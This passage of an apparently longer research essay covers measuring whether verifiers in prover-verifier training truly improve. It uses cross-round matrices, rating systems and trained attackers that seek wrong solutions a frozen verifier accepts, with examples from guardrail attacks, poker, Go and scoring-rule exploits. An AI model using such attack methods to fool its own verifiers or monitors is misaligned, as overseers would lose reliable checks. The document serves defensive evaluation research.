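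The same idea could work in prover–verifier training. Researchers could train five sneaky provers in each round, add the solutions of four to the verifier's training data, and save the fifth to test later verifiers on an attacker whose output they had never seen. If the verifiers rejected the four training provers' wrong solutions much more often than the fifth's, they would have learned to spot those provers' particular tricks better than to check maths.

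Testing on a held-out prover is informative only if that prover differs enough from the others. Five provers with the same initial weights, prompt and reward may find the same tricks, so the fifth's solutions would resemble the others' even if the verifier never saw them. Simione and Nolfi grouped opponents by which individuals could beat them, not by how they behaved. For provers, this would mean comparing which verifiers each one fools, since two provers that write very differently might exploit the same weakness. Researchers could also vary the prompt, the reward or the base model, and hold out the provers whose results differ most from the others.

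Held-out provers also become a less reliable test if researchers use them to make decisions. If a team tries ten data mixtures and keeps the one that scores best against the held-out provers, that score is probably too high, just as Kirchner and colleagues' choice of mixture could have inflated the rise in their step counts. Simione and Nolfi selected robots partly by their scores against the validation opponents, so the test against robots from other runs is stronger evidence.

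*Digital Red Queen* evolved a series of programs from each of 96 human-written starting programs in its main experiment, then tested them against 317 human-written programs that had no part in training or selection. The average evolved program beat or tied a growing share of these opponents over the rounds, whether it had trained against only the latest champion or a longer history. Training against past opponents can therefore accompany progress against new ones. However, the human-written programs did not adapt, so the test doesn't show how the evolved programs would do against an opponent designed to beat them.

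## Pairing provers and verifiers from every round

Testing saved provers against later verifiers covers only half of the possible pairings, because it never runs a later prover against an earlier verifier. Researchers who have saved both models after every round can test the remaining pairings too. Let A(i, j) be the share of prover i's wrong solutions that verifier j accepts, on problems that neither model has trained on. As in replay, the thresholds must be set so that every verifier accepts the same share of one common set of correct solutions.

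Three rounds of training give a 3 × 3 matrix, with a row for each prover and a column for each verifier. The training log contains only the diagonal, where each prover is paired with the verifier it trained against. Changes along a row come from the verifiers, since the prover is fixed, and changes down a column come from the provers.

Because A(i, j) counts only wrong solutions, a prover that has gone back to answering most problems correctly can still have high values in its row. Researchers should therefore record each prover's share of wrong answers next to its row.

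### Two runs with the same training curve

Suppose the false-acceptance rate falls from 60% to 40% to 20% in each of two training runs. These invented matrices both have that diagonal.

| | Run A: verifier 1 | Run A: verifier 2 | Run A: verifier 3 | Run B: verifier 1 | Run B: verifier 2 | Run B: verifier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover 1 | 60% | 35% | 12% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Prover 2 | 65% | 40% | 16% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
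| Prover 3 | 70% | 45% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Runs A and B can't be told apart from their training curves. In run A, every prover gets fewer wrong solutions past each new verifier, and every verifier accepts more wrong solutions from each new prover. Both models improved, and the verifier improved more. In run B, the three verifiers perform identically against any given prover, and each prover is weaker than the one before.

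*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* cites the defender's rising robustness during training as complementary evidence that the defender learns to counter new attacks. The robustness curve is a diagonal, so on its own it would fit run B as well as run A.

The diagonal, which pairs each attacker with the defender from the same round, can also hide an attacker's progress. In *GPT-Red*, the attacker's success rate during training dipped whenever the defender learned to resist its current strategy. But when saved attackers were paired with saved defenders, later attackers did better against nearly all of the defenders. Attackers trained against a fixed defender were strong mainly against that defender.

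### Splitting the fall between the two models

The matrix also shows how many of the 40 points came from each model. Starting from prover 1 and verifier 1, we can replace one model with its round 3 version, note the change, and then replace the other.

| | Verifier's part | Prover's part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, verifier replaced first | 12 − 60 = −48 | 20 − 12 = +8 | −40 |
| Run A, prover replaced first | 20 − 70 = −50 | 70 − 60 = +10 | −40 |
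| Run A, average of both orders | −49 | +9 | −40 |
| Run B, either order | 0 | −40 | −40 |

The order matters in run A because the value of a better prover depends on the verifier it faces. Prover 3 gets 10 points more than prover 1 past verifier 1, but only 8 points more past verifier 3. The difference between those two numbers is the interaction term,

A(3, 3) − A(1, 3) − A(3, 1) + A(1, 1) = 20 − 12 − 70 + 60 = −2.

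It equals the sum of the two pairings that trained together minus the sum of the two that did not. If it is near zero, the split hardly depends on the order, and the average is a fair summary.

It can be much larger. In a third invented run, each prover exploits quirks of the verifier from its own round, and its tricks work poorly against verifiers from other rounds.

| Run C | Verifier 1 | Verifier 2 | Verifier 3 |
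|---|---|---|---|
| Prover 1 | 60% | 10% | 5% |
| Prover 2 | 15% | 40% | 5% |
| Prover 3 | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The diagonal is the same as before, but the interaction term is now 60 + 20 − 5 − 10 = +65. If we replace the verifier first, it accounts for −55 and the prover for +15. If we replace the prover first, it accounts for −50 and the verifier for +10, as if the verifier had become worse. The averages, −22.5 for the verifier and −17.5 for the prover, match neither calculation, and it would be a mistake to report them as the two models' contributions.

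The two orders are also biased in opposite directions. Replacing the verifier first means comparing verifiers 1 and 3 on prover 1's solutions. This is a replay test, so it favours verifier 3. Replacing the prover first means comparing them on prover 3's solutions, which neither verifier has trained on. This comparison is biased against verifier 3, because prover 3 learned to exploit verifier 3 and never trained against verifier 1.

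Reporting both figures is therefore more informative than reporting their average. In run A, verifier 3 is 50 points ahead even in the comparison biased against it. In run C, one figure is a 55-point improvement and the other a 10-point decline, so the corners of the matrix cannot show whether the verifier improved.

The same idea works for the whole table. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, study tables of scores in which the rows are AI agents and the columns are tasks. After subtracting the overall average, they give each agent an average skill s and each task an average difficulty d, and write each score as

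S(i, j) = s(i) − d(j) + leftover.

If the leftovers are all zero, the averages explain the table completely. Here the provers are the agents and the verifiers are the tasks. In run A, the overall average is 40.3%, the provers' skills rise from −4.7 to +4.7 points, and the verifiers' difficulties rise from −24.7 to +24.3. No leftover is as large as one point. In run C, the leftovers on the diagonal are 26, 19 and 16 points, so skills and difficulties alone describe that run badly.

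### Sampling error and cost

Each entry is an estimate from a limited number of solutions. If a verifier accepts 20% of 400 wrong solutions, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400), or 2 points, and the 95% margin is about ±4 points. The 8-point gain between provers 1 and 3 against verifier 3 has a margin of about ±5, so it is probably real. The interaction term combines four entries, and its margin in run A is about ±8, so its value of −2 is indistinguishable from zero.

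Comparisons along a row are more precise than these margins suggest, because all the verifiers score the same solutions and a batch that happens to be easy is easy for all of them. Comparisons down a column lack this advantage, although using the same problems for every prover helps.

These margins don't cover chance differences between training runs. A second verifier trained on the same data with another random seed could differ from the first by more than 4 points, and adding more solutions would not reveal it.

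The number of pairings grows with the square of the number of rounds, from 25 for five rounds to 100 for ten. Total compute grows more slowly at first, because each prover generates its solutions only once. With 400 solutions per prover, going from five rounds to ten doubles the number of solutions, from 2,000 to 4,000, and quadruples the number of scores, from 10,000 to 40,000. Scoring probably takes less compute than generating solutions when the verifier is much smaller than the prover, as it was in the main 2024 runs.

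A team with little computing power could also run only the corners of the matrix. Training already produces A(1, 1) and A(3, 3), so separating the prover's and verifier's contributions to the fall takes two more pairings, A(1, 3) and A(3, 1). The full matrix is needed only to see what happened between the first and last rounds.

In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) developed a guardrail that decides whether an AI agent may carry out an action, against an attacker that tries to get harmful actions approved. Both sides improved by rewriting a library of plain-language instructions, with no change to model weights. After four updates to each side, the researchers ran every attacker against every guardrail on 65 pairs of tasks, each with one harmless and one harmful goal. The resulting matrix is small enough for sampling error to matter.

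Averaged over the attackers, the attack success rate fell from 51.0% against the initial guardrail to 36.5% after one guardrail update and 32.7% after two. It then stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%, so the last two updates did not improve the guardrail overall. Each newly updated attacker did slightly better than its predecessor against the current guardrail, by 1.6, 4.7 and 1.6 points. Man and colleagues point out that one task pair accounts for about 1.5 points, so these gains amount to roughly one, three and one pairs.

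The 65 pairs were also the training tasks, so the researchers acknowledge that the matrix describes training and does not estimate performance on new tasks. They used it to choose which guardrail to deploy. Instead of the final one, they picked the guardrail from after the second update, which had the lowest average and the lowest worst-case attack success rate. A team training provers and verifiers could choose its verifier the same way, provided it then measured the chosen verifier on fresh problems.

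### Master and dominance tournaments

Coevolution researchers built the same matrix in the 1990s. Nolfi and Floreano's "master tournament" tests the champions of all generations against one another, which fills the whole matrix, whereas CIAO plots cover only current and past opponents. Miconi and Channon describe the master tournament as two CIAO triangles, one for each population, joined along the diagonal.

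A full master tournament for 500 generations needs 250,000 contests, which was more physical simulations of their block-built creatures than Miconi and Channon could run. They sampled about every tenth champion from each population, which gave a 50 × 50 matrix with a hundredth as many contests. Sampling loses short-lived changes but keeps long trends, and the smaller matrix was easier to read because it had less noise. Prover–verifier runs have few enough rounds to include every one. Saved copies from within a round could number in the hundreds, though, and sampling those would help.

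Two creatures with nearly identical columns in the matrix beat and lost to the same opponents, so Miconi and Channon inferred that they probably fought in a similar way. In one run, a population had a champion that could beat every opponent the other population would ever produce. The next sampled champion replaced it by doing better against the current opponent, but then lost to later opponents that the old champion would have beaten. Miconi and Channon attributed this to over-specialisation. In prover–verifier training, the corresponding sign would be a mid-run verifier whose whole column is lower than the final verifier's.

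Another pattern arose when a new kind of opponent appeared that nothing in the rival population could beat. The creature that lost to it least badly became champion, even though that creature did poorly against many other opponents. An alarming entry in the matrix may therefore reflect a sudden change in the other model.

The dominance tournament takes fewer contests than either method. With two populations, a new dominant strategy has to beat all the earlier dominant strategies on the other side. The result is a short list of when each dominant strategy appeared. Miconi and Channon object that this discards a lot of information and that nobody knows how well it follows the course of a run.

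In the invented runs, a prover beats a verifier if the verifier accepts at least 30% of the prover's wrong solutions, and loses otherwise. In run A, verifier 3 beats provers 1 and 2 and becomes dominant. In run B, no later verifier becomes dominant because prover 1 beats them all. The tournament correctly separates the runs, but it also makes prover 2 dominant in run B because verifier 1 accepts 40% of its wrong solutions, even though prover 2 is weaker than prover 1.

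All of these methods depend on which individual represents a generation. Bader-Natal and Pollack argue that tables built only from each generation's best player miss many failures in the rest of the population, so they average over every pair of players instead. For each generation of opponents, they record +1 if the current generation does better against it than the oldest generation does, −1 if it does worse and 0 if there is no difference, and then average these scores. In a simple number game where each player's true quality was known, this measure followed it closely.

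Applied to verifiers, the measure gives verifier 3 a score of +1 in run A and 0 in run B. It ignores the size of an improvement, so a one-point gain against every prover would also score +1. Each entry A(i, j) averages over all of a prover's wrong solutions. This avoids the problem with champions but can hide a small group of solutions that nearly always fool the verifier.

### Tournaments between generators and discriminators

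Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, are a closer match because the two sides have different jobs. A generator produces images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. In *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) trained a GAN on photographs of house numbers, saved 20 copies of each network during training, and ran a tournament that matched every generator with every discriminator.

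In each match, the discriminator judged a batch of 64 generated images and a batch of real ones. Every image it misjudged counted as a win for the generator. Because some images were real, a discriminator could not do well by calling everything fake. In prover–verifier training, fixing the acceptance rate for correct solutions similarly prevents a verifier from doing well by rejecting everything.

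Olsson and colleagues summarised the results with a win rate and a skill rating. The win rate averages a generator's results over all the discriminators. The skill rating uses Glicko-2, a system designed for human players, which gives more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. Both measures rose during training, tracking progress about as well as a standard image-quality score. On 70,000 hand-drawn pictures of apples, the skill rating followed the visible improvement better than two standard scores, one of which stopped improving at iteration 1,300 while the generated drawings kept getting better.

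The researchers then left out matches between copies from distant points in training. The average win rate was no longer informative, because strong generators faced only strong discriminators, but the skill rating still tracked the improvement. A team with many provers and verifiers could skip distant pairings to save computation, but these include the corners A(1, 3) and A(3, 1), which the split between the two models depends on. Olsson and colleagues also note that the distant matches were among the most informative.

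In a simpler experiment, a generator learned to imitate a basic statistical distribution almost perfectly by iteration 8,000. The discriminators trained alongside it after that point had nothing left to distinguish, and their judgments became useless even on earlier generators' output. Discriminators trained against ten past generators could still distinguish, and ratings based on them matched the generator's true quality better.

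A verifier whose prover has stopped producing useful wrong solutions might similarly lose abilities, and the numbers in its column would then be high. Kirchner and colleagues mixed in old provers' solutions, which is similar to the remedy that worked here.

### Cycles and single ratings

Ratings are convenient because they turn a whole matrix into one number for each model. Elo, the classic system from chess, gives player i a rating r(i) and predicts that i beats j with probability

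1 / (1 + 10^((r(j) − r(i)) / 400)).

According to *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), Elo remains widely used, including for ranking language models on Chatbot Arena. The formula assumes skill is transitive. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, Elo must predict that A beats C about 84% of the time.

A cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock–paper–scissors, breaks this assumption. Elo gives the three players equal ratings and predicts that each has a 50% chance of winning any contest, even though each result is certain. Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle among three Go programs, two of them versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo.

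| Contest | Actual result | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value network) against AlphaGo (policy network) | Wins 70% | Wins 41% |
| AlphaGo (policy network) against Zen | Wins 100% | Wins 67% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value network) | Wins 60% | Wins 42% |

Elo picked the wrong winner in two of the three contests. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) reports that players have also seen cycles in the video games StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II, and proposes scores that measure how cyclic a table of results is.

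Provers don't compete with provers, so a cycle has to run through both models, like the one Simione and Nolfi describe. Suppose prover 1 gets 60% of its wrong solutions past verifier 1 but 10% past verifier 2, while prover 2 gets 10% past verifier 1 and 60% past verifier 2. Each prover and each verifier averages 35%. Ratings would therefore rank the two provers equally and the two verifiers equally, and would predict about 35% for every pairing, although the actual rates are all 10% or 60%.

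In terms of the earlier split, the whole pattern is interaction. A run that stopped partway through such a cycle, while the verifier was ahead, would show a falling fooling rate that more training would reverse. The matrix contains a warning sign if the last verifier does worse than an earlier one against some of the saved provers.

One of those warnings would not prove a cycle, since a verifier can also forget at random. To tell cycling from drift in rock–paper–scissors, Cartlidge and Bullock marked every generation in which one population's best player mostly chose Paper or the other's mostly chose Rock. The marks appeared in a repeating order with cycling but not with drift. Researchers could record the most common kind of error in each round's wrong solutions, such as misread questions or wrong units, and check whether the kinds of error also appear in a repeating order.

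Balduzzi and colleagues extended Elo by giving each player extra numbers that describe its place in a cycle, and the extended version correctly predicted the winner in all three Go contests. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) notes that the extension describes the results more accurately but does not by itself produce a rating.

Averages also depend on which models they include. Balduzzi and colleagues show that adding copies of an opponent that a player beats raises the player's Elo rating. A verifier's average has the same problem. If the final verifier accepts 40% of prover 1's wrong solutions and 10% from each of provers 2 and 3, its average is 20%. Adding five more saved copies of prover 3 lowers the average to about 14%, although the verifier has not changed.

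Their remedy, Nash averaging, treats the matrix as a game. One player chooses a mixture of provers to get as many wrong solutions accepted as possible, and the other chooses a mixture of verifiers to keep acceptance low. Each verifier's score is its acceptance rate against the mixture of provers chosen when neither player can do better by switching. In run A, the first player always chooses prover 3, so the verifiers score 70%, 45% and 20%. In run B, the first player always chooses prover 1, and all three verifiers score 60%. Adding copies of any prover would not change these scores.

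Ignoring duplicates has drawbacks too. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports some counter-intuitive effects of requiring that copies of a task make no difference. A developer who expects one kind of attack to be far more common than another may also want to give it more weight. Soundness has to hold against the strongest attacker in a class, so the highest entry in each verifier's column is a simpler and more relevant measure of it than any average.

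### Provers from separate runs

A prover's results against the verifiers it trained with may be a poor guide to how it would do against other verifiers. Miconi and Channon compare testing a creature only against opponents from its own run to testing a model on its training data. They took populations from two separate runs and matched each sampled champion against champions from the other populations.

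The two best creatures, the 34th and 36th of 50 sampled from one population, beat nearly all of 150 opponents. Both had perfect records against the opponents in their own run, but so did four others from the same population that did much worse against outsiders. Some champions in the other run had also beaten every opponent they evolved with, because those opponents were weak. After the tenth sample, the champions' population was far weaker against outsiders than a rival population from the first run that had never had a perfect record.

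Pairing models from separate training runs is also practical with neural networks. Olsson and colleagues found that discriminators could usefully judge images from generators they had never trained with, including one that was not part of a GAN. For language models, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports that its defender was relatively robust against the attacker it trained with, which it says is to be expected. The paper also tested that attacker against defenders from other training runs.

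A team doing prover–verifier training could run the whole procedure two or three times and test each run's verifiers on the other runs' provers. These provers have not adapted to the verifiers, and their solutions are not in the verifiers' training data, so the test avoids both biases of the earlier split. But like held-out provers, they make a useful test only if they differ enough from the provers the verifiers trained against.

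A matrix, however large, can compare verifiers only on the attacks its provers make. If all three provers in a run stopped training too early, the matrix won't test the verifiers on attacks those provers might have learned with more training.

| Undertrained run | Verifier 1 | Verifier 2 | Verifier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover 1 | 12% | 6% | 2% |
| Prover 2 | 13% | 7% | 2% |
| Prover 3 | 14% | 8% | 3% |

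The acceptance rate falls along every row and rises down every column, and the interaction term is −1 point. The split attributes −10 or −11 points to the verifier and +1 or +2 to the prover, which looks like a smaller version of run A. All three verifiers might still accept 60% of the wrong solutions from a prover trained for ten times as long. Adding rounds, solutions or runs with the same short training would make the numbers more precise, but the table would still not include that prover, and the final verifier's worst case would still appear to be 3%.

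## Training new attackers against the finished verifier

A table of saved provers and verifiers covers only the attacks that the saved provers learned. To look for others, researchers can freeze each round's verifier and train new attackers against it, some for much longer than the original sneaky prover. This test doesn't use the original prover, so the result doesn't depend on whether that prover had collapsed, lost earlier attacks or stopped training too early.

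Researchers set each frozen verifier's threshold as in the earlier tests, train several attackers against it, save copies during training, and pick the copy that gets wrong solutions accepted most often. The result for each verifier is its false-acceptance rate against its strongest attacker.

One training budget should match the original sneaky prover's, so researchers can compare the new attackers' results with the logged ones. If the original prover fooled the round 4 verifier on 5% of problems and new attackers with the same budget fool it on 40%, the original was a weak adversary. If the new attackers also reach about 5%, researchers can use the larger budgets to check whether the rate stays that low with more training.

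Measuring the strongest attacker on the same problems used to pick it exaggerates its success. If ten attackers would each get exactly 20% of their wrong solutions accepted in the long run, and each is measured on 400 wrong solutions, the highest of their ten measured rates would be about 23% on average. The final measurement therefore needs fresh problems. The false-acceptance rate can also be misleadingly high if an attacker answers nearly every problem correctly and gets its few wrong solutions accepted. Requiring every attacker to be wrong on at least 90% of problems prevents this.

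### Why prompting an attacker is not enough

Instructing a model to deceive takes far less compute than training it to. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* tested its verifier against two prompted provers, one with more elaborate instructions than the other. The verifier accepted 6.1% of wrong answers from one and 9.1% from the other. The provers could answer the verifier's challenges for up to 12 rounds of dialogue, but they learned nothing from one dialogue to the next, so these rates do not cover provers that adapt. The difference between the rates could easily be chance (p = 0.307), so there is no good evidence that the more elaborate instructions made a stronger attacker.

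Other results in the same paper suggest that neither prover was strong. When the same prover model answered the same 198 science questions honestly, its first answer was wrong on 47 of them, and the verifier accepted seven of those answers (14.9%) unchanged. The verifier therefore accepted honest mistakes at least as often as deliberate ones. The comparison is rough, because seven is a small number and the 47 questions were probably harder than average. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions, the same verifier accepted 134 of 417 honest wrong answers (32.1%).

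Drawing more samples from an existing prover doesn't replace training a new one. Hammond and Adam-Day approximated the worst case by running their trained models ten times on each problem and counting the problems on which the verifier was wrong every time. This finds problems that the verifier reliably gets wrong with those provers. If the verifier were wrong half the time on a problem, it would be wrong in all ten runs only about 0.1% of the time, but an attacker with ten attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

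Image recognition researchers learned in the late 2010s that testing against a fixed set of attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. Many published defences withstood the attacks in their own papers but failed against attacks that other researchers designed specifically for them. The same problem has appeared with language models. In 2026 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, agents resisted template attacks much better than they resisted an attacker that adapted.

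The first prover–verifier experiments included an adaptive attack. Anil and colleagues froze the trained verifier and continued to train the prover against it. They also adjusted the prover's messages directly to make them more convincing. The verifier withstood both attacks, though the researchers acknowledge that hard-to-find false proofs may exist.

### Best responses and exploitability

Game theorists call the strongest possible opponent for a fixed player its best response. For a verifier V, this is the attacker that gets the largest share of its wrong solutions accepted, out of all the attackers in a stated class. With A(P, V) for the share of attacker P's wrong solutions that V accepts, the exploitability of V is

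E(V) = max A(P, V),

where the maximum covers every P in the class. Verifier improvement is a fall in E(V) with completeness held fixed.

The formula is a special case of one from game theory. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define how far a player π falls short in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss as

v* − v(π, b(π)),

where b(π) is the best response to π, v(π, b(π)) is π's average result against it, and v* is the result that an optimal player can guarantee. If we count a verifier's result as minus its false-acceptance rate, an optimal verifier that accepts no wrong solutions gets 0. The shortfall is then the false-acceptance rate against the best response.

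Computing an exact best response is infeasible in large games such as full two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Timbers and colleagues therefore train an approximate one. They freeze one player, which makes its behaviour a fixed part of the environment, and use ordinary reinforcement learning to train the other player to exploit it. Their attacker also searches ahead through possible moves, using the frozen player's policy to predict its replies.

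They tested the approximation's accuracy on Leduc, a simplified poker game, and Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, both small enough to solve exactly. When the attacker used a neural network, it achieved between 86% and 97% of the true exploitability.

A strong player is not necessarily a strong attacker. In the same two games, Timbers and colleagues matched a weak neural-network player against CFR+, an algorithm that plays very close to optimally. CFR+ won 30% of the reward available against that player in Leduc and 87% in Liar's Dice, compared with 93% and 97% for the trained attacker. An optimal player guards against every opponent instead of exploiting one opponent's mistakes. In rock–paper–scissors, choosing at random is optimal, but it only breaks even against someone who always plays rock.

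*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) describes Solly, an agent trained to play a reduced version of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which players bid on how many times a digit appears across everyone's hands. In two-player games, a small network trained only to exploit Solly won 56% of 1,000 hands against it. OpenAI's o3, a far larger general-purpose model, won 45% of 1,000. Players who had competed for high stakes on Wall Street won 52% of 100 hands, too few hands to show whether they did better or worse than the network or o3.

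### Why a learned attacker gives only a lower bound

If an attacker gets 40% of its wrong solutions past a verifier, the verifier's exploitability is at least 40%. An attacker's failure doesn't set an upper limit, because a better attacker might succeed. Suppose the strongest attackers found reach 60% against the round 1 verifier and 15% against the round 4 verifier. The true worst cases might be 65% and 20%, which would be a large improvement, or 65% and 90%, which would mean the verifier got worse.

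The fall from 60% to 15% is evidence of improvement only if the attackers were about equally close to the best response both times. Poker experiments by Timbers and colleagues show how badly this condition can fail. They attacked three very simple strategies whose exploitability they could calculate, using their learned attacker and an existing one built on hand-written poker rules. The percentage for each poker attacker is the share of the true exploitability it achieved.

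| Strategy under attack | Learned attacker | Hand-written attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Plays at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

The true exploitability, in the game's betting units, is 2.33 for the strategy that always calls and 1.50 for the one that always folds. The learned attacker scored 1.61 and 1.50 against them, so its results alone would make the two look almost equally exploitable. The hand-written attacker did better against the strategy that always calls because its rules assume an opponent who does exactly that. The higher of the two attackers' scores is at least 98.9% of the true figure in every row. For verifiers, too, it is safer to run several different kinds of attacker and keep the highest result.

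An upper bound on exploitability requires a proof, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a case where one is possible. Suppose a language model claims that a conference schedule meets all of its 100 requirements, and a reviewer checks one at random. If the schedule has a conflict, the check has at least a 1 in 100 chance of covering it, whatever the model writes. A reviewer who carries out 90% of checks correctly needs more than 300 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a false claim from any prover down to 5%. A neural network that reads a whole solution and outputs a score has no known minimum chance of catching an error, so researchers have to estimate its exploitability by attacking it.

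### Choosing the attackers

The attacker should be at least as capable as the models that the verifier will check, because stronger models write errors that are harder to catch. A larger attacker may add little, though. Dewey and colleagues repeated their attack with bigger training batches and layers four times as large, and the score did not rise. They concluded that network size had not limited the original attacker, but a different learning method might still have found more.

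Whether the attacker learns at all can depend on the reward, because the verifier's raw score can guide it even while every attempt fails. Researchers should try more than one reward, since some verifiers in the 2024 experiments lasted longer against one kind of attacker but did not become reliably harder for another kind to fool. They can also give the attacker the true answer, as Kim and Lee did.

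A cold start trains the attacker from the base model, and a warm start continues from a model already trained to deceive, such as a saved sneaky prover. Cold starts make the comparison between verifiers fair, because no attacker begins with an advantage against one of them. A warm start may find exploits that a cold start would miss, but it can also keep the attacker repeating attacks that the verifier already rejects. Anil and colleagues used a warm start when they continued training their prover against the frozen verifier.

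How much the attacker knows about its target can change the test's result. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) trained agents for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies around a map of Europe. To test an agent, they put one exploiter in a game with six copies of that agent. On each turn, the exploiter sampled possible moves, simulated the copies' replies and chose the move with the best estimated outcome. A seventh copy in the exploiter's place would win about 14% of games.

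Their strongest exploiter took some of its candidate moves from the target and judged positions with the target's own network. A second kind had much less information. It took its moves from a model that imitated human players, judged positions with a network from a separate training run, and sampled only a few of the target's replies. It was meant to resemble a person learning to beat an agent after a few games.

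The strongest exploiters won up to 48% of games against the final agents, and the same kind of attack worked about as well against earlier versions. The exploiter with less information did worse against later versions, so testing with it alone would make the agents seem to have become harder to exploit.

When Anthony and colleagues matched saved copies of a Diplomacy agent from a single training run against one another, nearly every copy beat all the earlier ones. A team with only those results would have seen steady progress. Diplomacy has seven players who sometimes cooperate, so the results don't translate directly to a verifier. But a verifier could similarly improve against every saved prover, and against every attacker that knows little about the verifier, while its worst-case performance stayed the same.

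How much access the attackers should have depends on how developers will use the verifier. If they plan to train a model on its scores, the attackers should see the scores too. If the verifier will only check finished solutions from a model that never trains against it, attackers that see only its decisions may be enough. Giving an attacker the verifier's weights would be a harsher test than either use requires, but it would be more reassuring if that attacker failed.

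### Curves over the training budget

A verifier that only one very rare solution can fool has the same exploitability as one that accepts everything, if the best response succeeds 100% of the time against both. Timbers and colleagues make this point with chess, where an agent that loses only to one clever line of play is much better than one that always resigns, but both have the maximum exploitability. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs.

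Researchers combine the two measures in a curve that plots the highest false-acceptance rate any attacker has reached so far against the number of training steps. Because the curve uses the highest rate so far, the verifier does not look better when an attacker collapses late in training. In this invented example, each figure is the best of five attackers.

| Training steps | Round 0 verifier | Round 1 verifier | Round 4 verifier |
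|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 70% | 30% | 2% |
| 16,000 | 85% | 60% | 5% |
| 64,000 | 88% | 70% | 40% |

If the original sneaky prover trained for 4,000 steps in each round, the verifier would appear from the log to have become almost impossible to fool. The round 4 verifier is better than the earlier ones at every budget, but a developer who trains a model against it for 64,000 steps might end up with one that gets 40% of its wrong solutions accepted. The curves for the first two verifiers are levelling off, while the round 4 curve is still climbing steeply, so its final height is unknown. A curve that has stayed flat can also rise suddenly, as the round 4 curve does after 16,000 steps.

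Timbers and colleagues trained a Go agent with the same design as AlphaZero, DeepMind's system that learns by playing against itself. The agent won every game against two established Go programs. The more simulations it ran before each move, the longer an attacker took to find a way to beat it, but the attacker found a highly effective exploit at every setting. An evaluator would have needed to measure both the steps to exploit, to see that extra simulations helped, and the attacker's final success, to see that no setting was safe.

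The attacker kept playing until the board was nearly full, and when both players passed, the game software scored the game as a win for the attacker. Human players would have removed some of the attacker's stones as captured and declared the agent the winner. Until the end, the agent predicted that it would win. Timbers and colleagues suspect that it had seen such positions only early in its training and had forgotten that they led to a loss under the software's rules.

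Attackers in prover–verifier training could exploit scoring rules in a similar way. If the grading program compares answers as plain text, it will mark "1,200" wrong when the stored answer is "1200". An attacker would then earn reward for correct solutions with a comma in the answer, even though the verifier would be right to accept them. Researchers therefore need to read a sample of the accepted solutions that were marked wrong before counting them against the verifier.

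### A verifier the attack must break

If every attack on the round 4 verifier fails, the verifier may be robust, or the attacks may not work on any verifier. A positive control distinguishes these cases by running the same procedure on a verifier that should be breakable. The round 0 verifier is a natural choice because it was trained only on solutions from the base prover, and Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky-only attackers succeeded against round 0 verifiers. If an attack can't break that verifier, its failure against later ones isn't evidence that they are robust.

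Anil and colleagues included a control of this kind by running the attack on a verifier that had trained only with a cooperative prover. Its precision, the share of its yes answers that were right, fell to zero. The adversarially trained verifier withstood the same attack, and the two results together are much better evidence of its robustness than the second would be alone.

An attack that beats an easy control target can still be too weak for a harder one. Timbers and colleagues attacked saved copies of a chess agent built on the AlphaZero design. Their attacker beat the copy saved after 50,000 training updates but failed against every copy saved after 100,000 or more. They think the attacker, which started from a randomly initialised network, never won a game against the later copies and so had nothing to learn from.

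The later copies were not especially strong. The agent could not beat Stockfish, a standard chess program, above level 5. The attack was also less prepared than those in small games, where Timbers and colleagues tuned the settings repeatedly. In chess and Go, they reported the first runs that worked without bugs, because each experiment was expensive. To fix the chess failure, they suggest first training the attacker's network on games the agents play against each other.

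The results in Liar's Poker are easier to interpret. Dewey and colleagues froze Solly at many points in its training and trained new attackers against each frozen copy for a million steps. In the three-player game, each attacker faced two copies of Solly, and the researchers trained a separate attacker for each seat. Attackers earned an average of about 1 unit per hand, out of a possible 2, against the copy frozen after 10,000 steps, and about 0.25 against much later copies. Results against the later copies did not differ materially between seats.

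The attackers did steadily worse against better-trained copies of Solly but kept winning money, so they had not just stopped learning. This makes it more likely that Solly improved. Dewey and colleagues still describe the scores as a lower bound on how exploitable Solly is, since an ideal attacker might win more.

Researchers testing a verifier could make an equally hard control by planting a weakness in a copy of it. For example, they could train a copy of the round 4 verifier to accept solutions that confuse area with perimeter, while changing its other judgments as little as possible. If the attackers find that weakness in four runs out of five, their failure against the original verifier is much stronger evidence that it is robust. If they don't, they may also have missed a natural weakness that is equally hard to find. Planting several weaknesses, from common errors to rare ones, would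 show roughly how rare a flaw can be before the attackers miss it.

### How many failed attacks are enough

Attackers that differ only in their random seed can have very different luck, particularly when success depends on stumbling on the first convincing wrong solution. If each run finds an exploit with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each run has a p = 10% chance of finding an exploit in the verifier, all five runs fail 59% of the time, so the verifier is more likely than not to pass a test with five attackers. The table also shows the highest p that leaves at least a 5% chance that all the runs fail.

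| Runs, all failed | Chance of this if p = 10% | Highest p that fits the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% |
| 5 | 59% | 45% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 20 | 12% | 14% |
| 29 | 4.7% | 9.8% |

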